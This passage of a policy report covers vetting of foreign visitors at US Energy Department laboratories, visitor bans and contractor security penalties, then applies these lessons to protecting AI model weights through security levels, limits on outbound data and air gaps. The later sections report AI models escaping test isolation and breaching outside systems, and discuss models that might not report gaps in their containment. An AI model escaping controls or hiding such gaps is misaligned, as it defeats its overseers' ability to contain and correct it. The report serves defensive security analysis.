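3. The physicist fills in a questionnaire on ten years of jobs, all degrees, publications, co-authors, patents and current funding. It also asks about money from the Chinese government, service in its military or intelligence agencies, and close relatives who work for it.
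4. Staff compare the work with DOE's risk matrix, a list of unclassified technologies that need protection but that classification and export rules don't cover. It includes parts of AI and quantum research.
5. Other government agencies search their records for information on the physicist, which DOE calls an indices check.
6. A counterintelligence officer gives advice, and the laboratory director or another US citizen with the authority makes the decision.

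If the work falls in a restricted part of the matrix, DOE's local office must agree to go ahead, and the laboratory must explain how the United States would benefit. DOE's intelligence office then does a deeper check, and an under secretary decides.

Berkeley Lab (2026) tells hosts to allow 60 days for the review of anyone from a sensitive country, and reports that reviews take nearly that long. The list of sensitive countries includes the countries of risk, along with others. Reviews are repeated every two years.

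Such checks work best on people who already have a suspicious record. They can't find much on a student whom an intelligence service recruits after the visit begins. Suppose 8,000 people apply in a year and one in 1,000 intends to steal something. If vetting catches half of those eight people and wrongly rejects 2 percent of everyone else, the laboratories stop four would-be thieves, admit the other four, and turn away about 160 harmless scientists. These rates are invented, but at any plausible rates a laboratory has to limit what approved visitors can do.

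### What an account can reach

The order counts remote login as access, so a scientist working from Beijing may need approval too. Approval lets the scientist work on a project, but the account's settings determine what they can open. On a well-run open supercomputer, they can open only their own files, shared project files, and software installed for everyone.

Users also run their own programs on the machine. A hostile user who knows of an unpatched flaw in the operating system could therefore try to exploit it to gain administrative rights, without first having to phish someone as an outside hacker might.

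Lobsenz reported in Defense Daily that Gregory Friedman, then Inspector General, was concerned about an NNSA laboratory letting researchers from non-sensitive countries bring in their own laptops. A laptop connected to an internal network is already behind the outer firewall.

The order has a large exception for "user facilities", which outside scientists apply to use for their own research. Oak Ridge and Argonne run their open supercomputers as user facilities. Research under a user agreement at these laboratories does not need the risk-matrix review. A Chinese researcher who wanted to do AI work on Frontier would still need the questionnaire and the indices check, but the request would not go through the matrix to an under secretary. People from sensitive countries that are not in the "risk" group can start before their indices checks are finished.

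There is little public evidence of how well the laboratories confine these accounts. Cotton and Lee cited a DOE finding that thousands of remote users work with limited oversight. According to the DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025), DOE's assessors held two workshops that year to develop an initial framework for assessing supercomputers across the department.

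### From the Cox report to the 2025 ban

In 1999, a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on US nuclear weapons. A presidential panel under former senator Warren Rudman called for a more independent agency to run the weapons laboratories, and Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) that autumn. The same law stopped most visits to those laboratories by citizens of sensitive countries until officials certified that safeguards were in place.

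The moratorium ended, but the requirement for background checks remained in the U.S. Code, under *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*. DOE issued the first version of its current order on foreign visitors in 2004, according to *Testimony of Mr. Jeremy Ison* (2026). In 2019, DOE introduced the risk matrix and prohibited participation in foreign talent programmes, through which governments recruit scientists who work elsewhere.

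In June 2024, the Biden administration objected to a House proposal to bar Chinese and Russian citizens from the weapons sites, arguing that DOE already screened visitors (ExchangeMonitor, *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors goes too far*, 2024). Congress passed a broader version that December. Since April 15, 2025, the law has barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public parts of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. It also covers nuclear weapons factories and sites that support naval reactors. The final bill exempted people who were also US citizens or permanent residents, according to Ambrose (2024).

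The government can waive the ban for an individual if it certifies to Congress, 30 days ahead, that the visit serves national security and won't reveal classified information. Ison testified in July 2026 that the three laboratories had revoked the access of everyone the ban covered except three people with waivers. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Communication to the LANSCE User Community* announced that the laboratory's neutron science centre would cancel both building access and computer accounts for people covered by the ban.

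The other laboratories have tightened their rules without imposing a ban. From December 2025, visitors from sensitive countries needed DOE's approval before they arrived at Berkeley Lab, and employees from countries of risk could no longer host them. In August 2026, Congress was considering the GATE Act, which would extend the ban to all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the list. DOE could still grant waivers but would have to tell Congress about each one within 30 days.

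### The security case for restriction

Cotton and Lee argue that Chinese law obliges every citizen to help the country's intelligence services on demand, wherever they live. If that is right, a clean background check offers limited reassurance, since an honest scientist could come under pressure later. But the law's existence doesn't show how often China uses it on laboratory visitors. Pressure through relatives could also work on a naturalized US citizen, and neither the ban nor DOE's visitor rules apply to US citizens.

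Supporters of restriction also point to scientists who have already left. *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), by the intelligence company Strider, traced researchers who had worked at Los Alamos and later joined Chinese research programmes, some of them military. The Office of Senator Ernst (2025) released a letter that cites Strider's work and accuses China of recruiting laboratory scientists for weapons research.

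Strider's report is good evidence that valuable expertise went to China. It is weaker evidence of theft, because a career history doesn't show what anyone copied, and scientists may legally use what they learned from open research. Some would have gone home and done similar work without visiting Los Alamos. Network security would have made little difference, since the scientists carried the expertise in their heads.

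The House Select Committee on China found extensive research collaboration between DOE-funded scientists and China, and criticised the department for not setting up an office to review the risks of such collaboration until 2023. The committee relied heavily on publication and grant records, which support closer checks on joint projects. But scientists can write papers together without visiting each other, so a ban on visits would address only part of the problem.

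DOE's Ison conceded in testimony that "unclassified does not always mean low risk", especially in technologies that rival governments have made a priority. This may be the strongest point, and Cotton has raised it about the Genesis Mission, which uses the laboratories' supercomputers for AI.

### The scientific case against a wider ban

Paul Dabbar, a former DOE under secretary for science, called for extending the ban beyond the weapons laboratories, MeriTalk reported. The main objection is that the laboratories would lose people they need. Chinese citizens held about 2,100 jobs there in 2025. Han reports in *US should consider barring Chinese citizens from its national labs, Senate hears* that foreign-born workers make up 19 percent of the US science and technology workforce, though that figure includes people from every country and naturalised citizens. Ison warned that blanket bans could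 harm American science.

Even the present rules make recruitment harder. A candidate from a sensitive country may have to wait 60 days to attend an interview at Berkeley Lab, and the lab suggests holding a video interview in the meantime. Some good candidates will presumably take another job first. Nobody has published how many the laboratories have lost this way, so the loss is as uncertain as the amount of espionage the rules prevent.

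Opponents can also point out that no public account of the main network breaches since 2003 blames a visiting scientist. Intruders, often working from abroad, used phishing emails, exposed servers and vendors' software. Barring visitors would not have stopped QTFY, which works for a company in Nanjing. At Los Alamos, Wen Ho Lee and the archivist both had authorised access to classified material.

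This argument shows that a visitor ban is a poor defence against hackers, but visitors can still do harm. A visitor who copies files that their account can open does nothing that looks like a breach. Visitors can also be targets, which is one reason the database that intruders sought at Oak Ridge in 2007 mattered.

The ban is easier to justify at the weapons laboratories, where much of the work is classified and already closed to foreign visitors. Open laboratories publish most of their results in journals, so a ban there would do more harm and protect less. Restricting particular technologies makes more sense at open laboratories, but the user-facility exception weakens that approach at the supercomputers, because a remote user may be able to work on one of those technologies.

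### How DOE directs a contractor

A DOE order binds federal employees directly, but a contractor has to follow it only if the contract says so. DOE therefore attaches a separate list of contractor requirements to an order, and a contracting officer writes the list into each contract. The contractor must pass the relevant requirements on to its subcontractors.

DOE can also penalize contractors financially for poor security. The contract for the Kansas City plant, which makes non-nuclear weapon parts, pays the operator's costs plus a fee based on performance, according to NNSA's *Modification No. 0147* (2021). DOE can reduce that fee if the operator handles security badly, just as it reduced the University of California's fee after the 2004 stand-down at Los Alamos.

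DOE can also impose civil penalties for security violations involving classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* (2005) now allow up to $187,668 for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. For certain operators, a year's penalties can't exceed the fees DOE paid them that year. DOE can't fine individual employees under these rules.

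DOE often sends a warning letter or negotiates a settlement instead of imposing a civil penalty. In a settlement, the contractor pays a smaller sum and agrees to fix the problem. In fiscal 2025, DOE resolved four information security cases, two by letter and two by settlement, and imposed no civil penalties. The letters went to the operators of Los Alamos and Livermore, where people kept bringing unauthorised devices into secure areas. DOE may also waive a penalty if it has already cut the contractor's fee for the same failure.

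### The Kansas City settlement

Honeywell Federal Manufacturing & Technologies, which runs the Kansas City plant, had three security incidents between June 2023 and February 2024. In one, someone sent classified information over a network outside the company's firewall. The other two involved "Sigma" information, nuclear weapon data that requires special authorisation. Visitors without that authorisation toured an area that housed such information, and a network application failed to check whether its users were authorised.

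Honeywell found the incidents itself and finished reporting them in April 2024. That September, the Department of Energy (2024) notified the company of a formal investigation that would include interviews and a site visit. The department told Honeywell to track its costs separately, because federal rules restrict reimbursement for such investigations. The contract pays the operator's costs, so taxpayers could otherwise have covered the company's defence.

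The two sides settled on August 28, 2025, according to the DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025), though the office's year-end report gives August 27. Honeywell agreed to pay $102,375 and complete a set of corrections. The settlement resolved "potential noncompliances" rather than proven violations, and the payment was not a civil penalty.

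At the maximum rate, three violations of one day each would have cost $563,004, more than five times the settlement. If the faulty application had been a continuing violation for 30 days, it alone could have cost about $5.6 million. DOE settled for less partly because of how Honeywell had reported, investigated and corrected the incidents.

The operator of Sandia paid $170,625 over a single incident in which it let a vendor use a Bluetooth device in a secure area. Sandia had not recognised this as a security incident, and DOE's enforcement office learned of it from an Inspector General's investigation that followed a complaint. The Department of Energy (2024) also required the operator to give up its right to appeal. Oak Ridge Today (2017) reported that Oak Ridge's operator agreed that year to pay $120,000 after disclosing classified information in material meant for the public. The operator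 had identified the problem itself, and DOE praised its response but found its first inquiry inadequate.

The difference between Kansas City and Sandia fits DOE's policy of treating contractors more leniently if they report their own mistakes, though three cases don't prove a pattern. The policy makes sense because DOE depends on contractors to tell it about most incidents. Its weakness is that the sums are small. The fee cut at Los Alamos was over 50 times the Kansas City payment, so a company that runs a large site probably worries more about its fee and keeping the contract than about such payments.

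### Where this leaves gaps

The penalties for classified information don't apply when an intruder steals ordinary research data. DOE has separate enforcement rules for unclassified controlled nuclear information, but much of the data on an open supercomputer is neither classified nor controlled in this way. If intruders copied all of that data, DOE would have to rely mainly on the contract and the fee to hold the contractor accountable.

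Rules for visitors also differ from site to site. Each laboratory's security plan sets out when visitors need an escort and how many one host can reasonably supervise. The order allows a counterintelligence consultation to replace an indices check in exceptional circumstances, but Berkeley Lab tells hosts that nobody from a sensitive country can get a faster review. Approval at Berkeley doesn't carry over to another laboratory. Some of this variation is sensible, since a particle accelerator and a weapons laboratory face different risks, but two laboratories can also treat the same person differently for no good reason.

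Contract changes are slow, and when DOE cancels an order, the old requirements still bind a contractor until somebody changes the contract. The March 2026 order also lets people with existing approvals wait until their next renewal to provide the new information, which could be almost two years away for a scientist from a country of risk. The Office of Enterprise Assessments reports that cuts in federal staff are already making cybersecurity harder to manage, so contract changes and reviews are unlikely to get faster.

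If a laboratory director rejects a counterintelligence officer's assessment of a visitor, the head of DOE's local office decides. If that official also disagrees with the counterintelligence officer, the case goes to a senior official at headquarters, who consults DOE's intelligence director. An under secretary settles any dispute between those two. Counterintelligence staff can therefore get a decision reviewed at a higher level but can't veto it, although Berkeley Lab says its local counterintelligence office gives formal sign-off.

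Managers can weigh the value of the research as well as the danger, which is a good reason to leave the decision with them. But they also benefit if the research goes ahead, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on others.

Responsibility for the security of computer systems can be similarly unclear. The Office of Enterprise Assessments is concerned about systems where several programmes, vendors or subcontractors each run part of the security while a single official accepts the risk for all of it. This confusion has also contributed to the recurring audit findings. At a supercomputer, one person may approve a foreign user, another may set up the account, and a third may have accepted the risk of running the machine years earlier. A laboratory could reduce the confusion by writing the account's limits into the approval, so that whoever accepts the risk knows what the user will be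 able to access.

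## Applying the laboratories' experience to AI developers

AI companies now run their models on laboratory supercomputers, so some laboratories guard a company's model weights as well as their own files. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and they are the company's most valuable files. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

### AI models and the Genesis Mission

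In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that Microsoft would help deploy it, and OpenAI said all three weapons laboratories would share it. By late August, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

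Copying a model's weights onto a classified network is fairly easy, but getting them out again could be very hard. Livermore lets users move little except text files off its classified network, because a reviewer has to read them. Nobody can tell whether a model contains a secret by reading its billions of weights, so a model further trained on warhead data would probably have to stay on the classified network permanently.

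The Genesis Mission involves many more outsiders. The executive order that launched it, the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires DOE to build a platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers, cloud services, federal scientific data and AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own). The platform must meet classification, supply-chain and federal cybersecurity standards. The order also gave DOE 120 days to plan how to securely add data from universities and companies. Outside collaborators must follow "uniform and stringent" rules on access and cybersecurity, and DOE must apply "the highest standards of vetting" to users.

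These are goals more than specifications. The order doesn't mention model weights, limit how much data may leave the platform or name anyone who can shut the platform down. It encourages but doesn't require other federal agencies that contribute data to adopt suitable security measures. The vetting requirement fits poorly with DOE's visitor order of March 2026, which exempts research at user facilities, including the open supercomputers, from the risk-matrix review.

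After a year, the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from its partners, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Its first new supercomputer, Lux, was running. Its funding was less certain. Darío Gil, the mission's director, had been asking Congress for more money for months (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*), and he disputed reports that the office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Security will presumably have to compete with research for this money, even though attackers could get in through any of the 369 institutions. One of the two groups that broke into Pacific Northwest in 2011 got in through a partner.

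### How the two kinds of organisation differ

| | Classified laboratory network | Open laboratory supercomputer | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most valuable files | Weapon designs and simulation codes | Unpublished research data | Model weights and training methods |
| Who needs access | Cleared staff with a work-related reason | Outside scientists, many of them foreign | Researchers, plus customers who use the model but never see the weights |
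| What a thief still needs | Nuclear material and factories | Often little, but journals will publish much of it anyway | Computers to run the model |
| Tolerable interruption | Weeks or months, at a high cost | Days or weeks | Perhaps hours for a public service |

A stolen model is unusually easy to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cited estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. These figures are old, but a thief still avoids nearly all the cost of training. A country that stole warhead simulation codes would have much more work left to do.

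Developers also tolerate less delay, because customers expect their models to be available online at any hour. This could change once AI can do most AI research. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect that a developer's best models will then be worth more for internal research than for serving customers. The developer would resemble a weapons laboratory, whose most important machines don't have to serve the public. It would lose fewer sales by adopting an air gap, though any delay to its research would do more harm.

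### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, limits on sharing accounts |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys for sensitive actions |
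| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, two people to approve sensitive code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outbound data, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information |

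Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND offered the levels as a rough guide rather than a compliance standard, and judged that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. Some developers may have been well short of SL5. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which SL2 rules out.

Two later documents extend the scale. Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of an SL5 standard in March 2026, with help from security staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The draft assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion and several years. It focuses on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds five parallel levels for the know-how behind a model, which is spread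 across code, messages and people's memories.

The laboratories' networks don't fit neatly on this scale. An open supercomputer is probably around SL2. It typically has two-factor login, but outsiders run their own programs on it and copy out their own results, so it would be a poor place to store valuable weights.

On their protected networks, the laboratories aim for roughly SL3, which calls for the kind of safeguards that federal contractors use for controlled unclassified information. They have sometimes fallen short, as in 2008, when staff at Los Alamos shared default passwords, a practice that didn't meet even SL1. SL3 isn't meant to stop state-backed groups, so their intrusions into these networks are to be expected.

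Classified networks are the hardest to match to a RAND security level. Their isolation resembles what SL5 calls for, but the one at Los Alamos held nothing above Secret, and its access controls were much weaker than its air gap. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, no more than 50 people may work directly with weights on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may make copies. The Los Alamos network had about 3,800 users in 2009, though not all of them could open everything. RAND warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, so the network was probably below SL4 overall in 2009.

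### How long it takes to steal a model

Suppose a developer's weights fill one terabyte, a size that RAND said some leading models had already reached in 2024. An intruder with full access to the weights still has to send them out of the developer's network. The table shows how long this takes at several outbound rates, for the whole file and for a version one-tenth the size.

| Outbound limit | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
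|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second, a fast office connection | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's SL5 limit) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5 percent of the weights a year (RAND's SL4 example) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND's SL3 example for one interface) | 285 years | 29 years |

The smaller file matters because a thief can round each weight to fewer digits and still have a good model, or may need only part of the model. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size.

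Oak Ridge's staff noticed the 2011 intrusion after four days. In that time, an intruder with a gigabit connection could have copied the full one-terabyte file 43 times. At one megabyte per second, the intruder could have copied the small version three times but could not have finished copying the full file. Jefferson's intruders had five weeks, long enough to copy the full file at that speed. In Mandiant's espionage cases, intruders went unnoticed for an average of 416 days. Under the SL4 limit, they could have taken 57 gigabytes in that time, a little over half of the small version.

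The SL5 limit covers everything that leaves an isolated network, including disks and paper, though it looks looser than the SL4 limit. Several people must review each item, and the storage devices must be too small to hold more than a hundredth of the weights. SL5 also keeps SL4's limit on continuous connections.

Limiting how fast data can leave a network gives defenders more time to stop a theft, even if they haven't noticed it yet. If the limit is built into hardware, such as a cable that can't carry data any faster, an intruder with a stolen administrator account can't raise it.

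A limit on outbound data works only where legitimate output is much smaller than the weights, as Thiergart and colleagues point out. Suppose a popular service sends customers a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each. That is about a terabyte of text every three days, so a limit that allowed it would barely slow someone stealing the weights. The limit suits training and research clusters much better. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure, and some thought it both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

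The limit also does little to protect smaller secrets. Wen Ho Lee's tapes held 806 megabytes, which would take six days to send under the SL4 limit for a one-terabyte model. A new training method could be smaller still, and RAND notes that someone can pass on some insights in a short conversation.

### Which laboratory practices transfer

The case for separate login systems applies almost unchanged to AI developers. After the breaches at Jefferson and Pacific Northwest, a developer's training cluster shouldn't accept the administrator accounts used for its office laptops. OpenAI made changes of this kind in August 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company removed vulnerable shared services from its research systems and reduced accounts' permanent privileges.

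Hartman recommended a single controllable crossing for accelerators, but this is harder for AI developers to arrange because they may train one model across several sites. The draft SL5 standard puts the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside one building, and forbids direct network connections between them. Staff would have to carry any large transfer on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. Developers would also have to keep track of portable media, which Los Alamos did badly, though a lost disk matters much less if the key travels separately.

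Developers should also practice disconnecting their systems. A two-week outage like the laboratories' in 2011 would be disastrous for a company that sells a model online. A developer could run its public service separately, like Jefferson's email, so that the service stays online when staff disconnect the research cluster, but the developer would have to test this before an attack.

Reporting incidents to a shared body is the practice that transfers least well to AI developers. The laboratories have one owner and still reported many incidents late. AI developers are competitors with no common owner, and they answer to several authorities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the company's duties under both Californian and European law. The automated exchange of warnings is the most promising part to copy because it reveals little about the sender.

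Attack testing by outsiders may transfer best. RAND's SL3 calls for an elite outside team with a large budget, access to the code and an employee's login, so that it can imitate an insider. At SL4, developers also place software beside the model weights that repeatedly attempts to copy itself out. A successful copy reveals a gap even if nobody anticipated it. Such testing is much tougher than an audit of written policies.

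### When the intruder is an AI agent

OpenAI had a strong reason to make its changes in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

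The laboratories didn't write their rules with AI intruders in mind. DOE can look into a visiting physicist's past, but an AI agent has no such history and can't go to prison. It also starts on the computing cluster itself, which outside hackers struggle to reach, and it may be very good at finding ways out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, says its Astra model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

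The closest parallel at a laboratory to a misbehaving AI model is a hostile user with an approved account. Similar controls are useful against both, such as narrow permissions, hardware limits on outbound data and logs that the user or model can't alter. Thiergart and colleagues treat misbehaving models as a distinct form of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to such models. The laboratories will also need such measures, since the Genesis Mission order calls for AI agents that automate research.

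In August, OpenAI paused many workloads until it could move them to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also began using models to attack its own security boundaries continually. This finds holes faster than a yearly audit, but the attacking model and the model being contained may share blind spots or reasons not to report a hole. Outside testers should therefore test the boundaries too.

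In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing certain advanced training runs. In October, the company said it would end internet access for its most advanced models during training, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the resulting system, in which models train without a live internet connection and monitoring software automatically stops a job if a model reaches the internet anyway. A central control can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

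That is very fast by laboratory standards. RIKEN took about 12 hours to shut down Fugaku after confirming the breach there. But the 35 seconds, like DOE's reporting deadlines, start only after somebody has recognised a problem, so a fast halt does not make up for a breach that goes unnoticed for four days. The bandwidth of the connection also matters more than the speed of the halt. If the same halt stopped file transfers, about 4 gigabytes could leave in 35 seconds at one gigabit per second, but over 400 gigabytes could leave at 100 gigabits per second. A fast halt therefore works best with a limit on outbound transfers.

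### Would air gaps and clearances slow research too much?

Such security measures would certainly slow some of the developers' work. Scientists without clearances lost access to Venado when it moved to a classified network, and Jefferson's accelerator team gave up its plan to stay permanently off the internet. RAND expects that popular machine-learning software would fail a strict SL4 review because it depends on so many outside components. A developer would have to spend heavily on securing that software or write its own. Requiring clearances would also exclude many foreign researchers, and companies can't issue them. The draft SL5 standard would replace clearances with five tiers of private vetting, but Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether that would be enough.

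The disruption to research depends largely on how many people need direct access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. RAND suggests a compromise in which up to 50 researchers can run any code they like on the weights, but each can take out only one gigabyte a month. Even if all 50 conspired, they would need 20 months to remove a one-terabyte file. Everyone else could use the model through an interface that never reveals the weights. For most researchers, this would be far less disruptive than working on a classified network.

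Companies may still spend too little on security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that each extra layer of protection costs a developer more, while much of the benefit goes to society. It recommends that the government share the cost and help provide air-gapped sites at secure locations. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, similarly proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. The laboratories' experience suggests that government support may not be enough, because their auditors found the same weaknesses year after year despite government ownership and money.

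### Did air gaps and clearances fail at the laboratories?

Of the laboratories' known losses, only those involving insiders happened despite these measures. The publicly known network intrusions were on unclassified systems, which had no air gap and many users without clearances, so they are evidence of what happens without the measures. The known losses of classified files at Los Alamos involved people with authorised access, such as Lee and the archivist, and neither clearances nor air gaps can fully stop such people.

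The public record can't show that the air gaps always held. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the methods a thief might use. A developer that adopts the laboratories' air gap should therefore also limit how much any one person or AI agent can copy.
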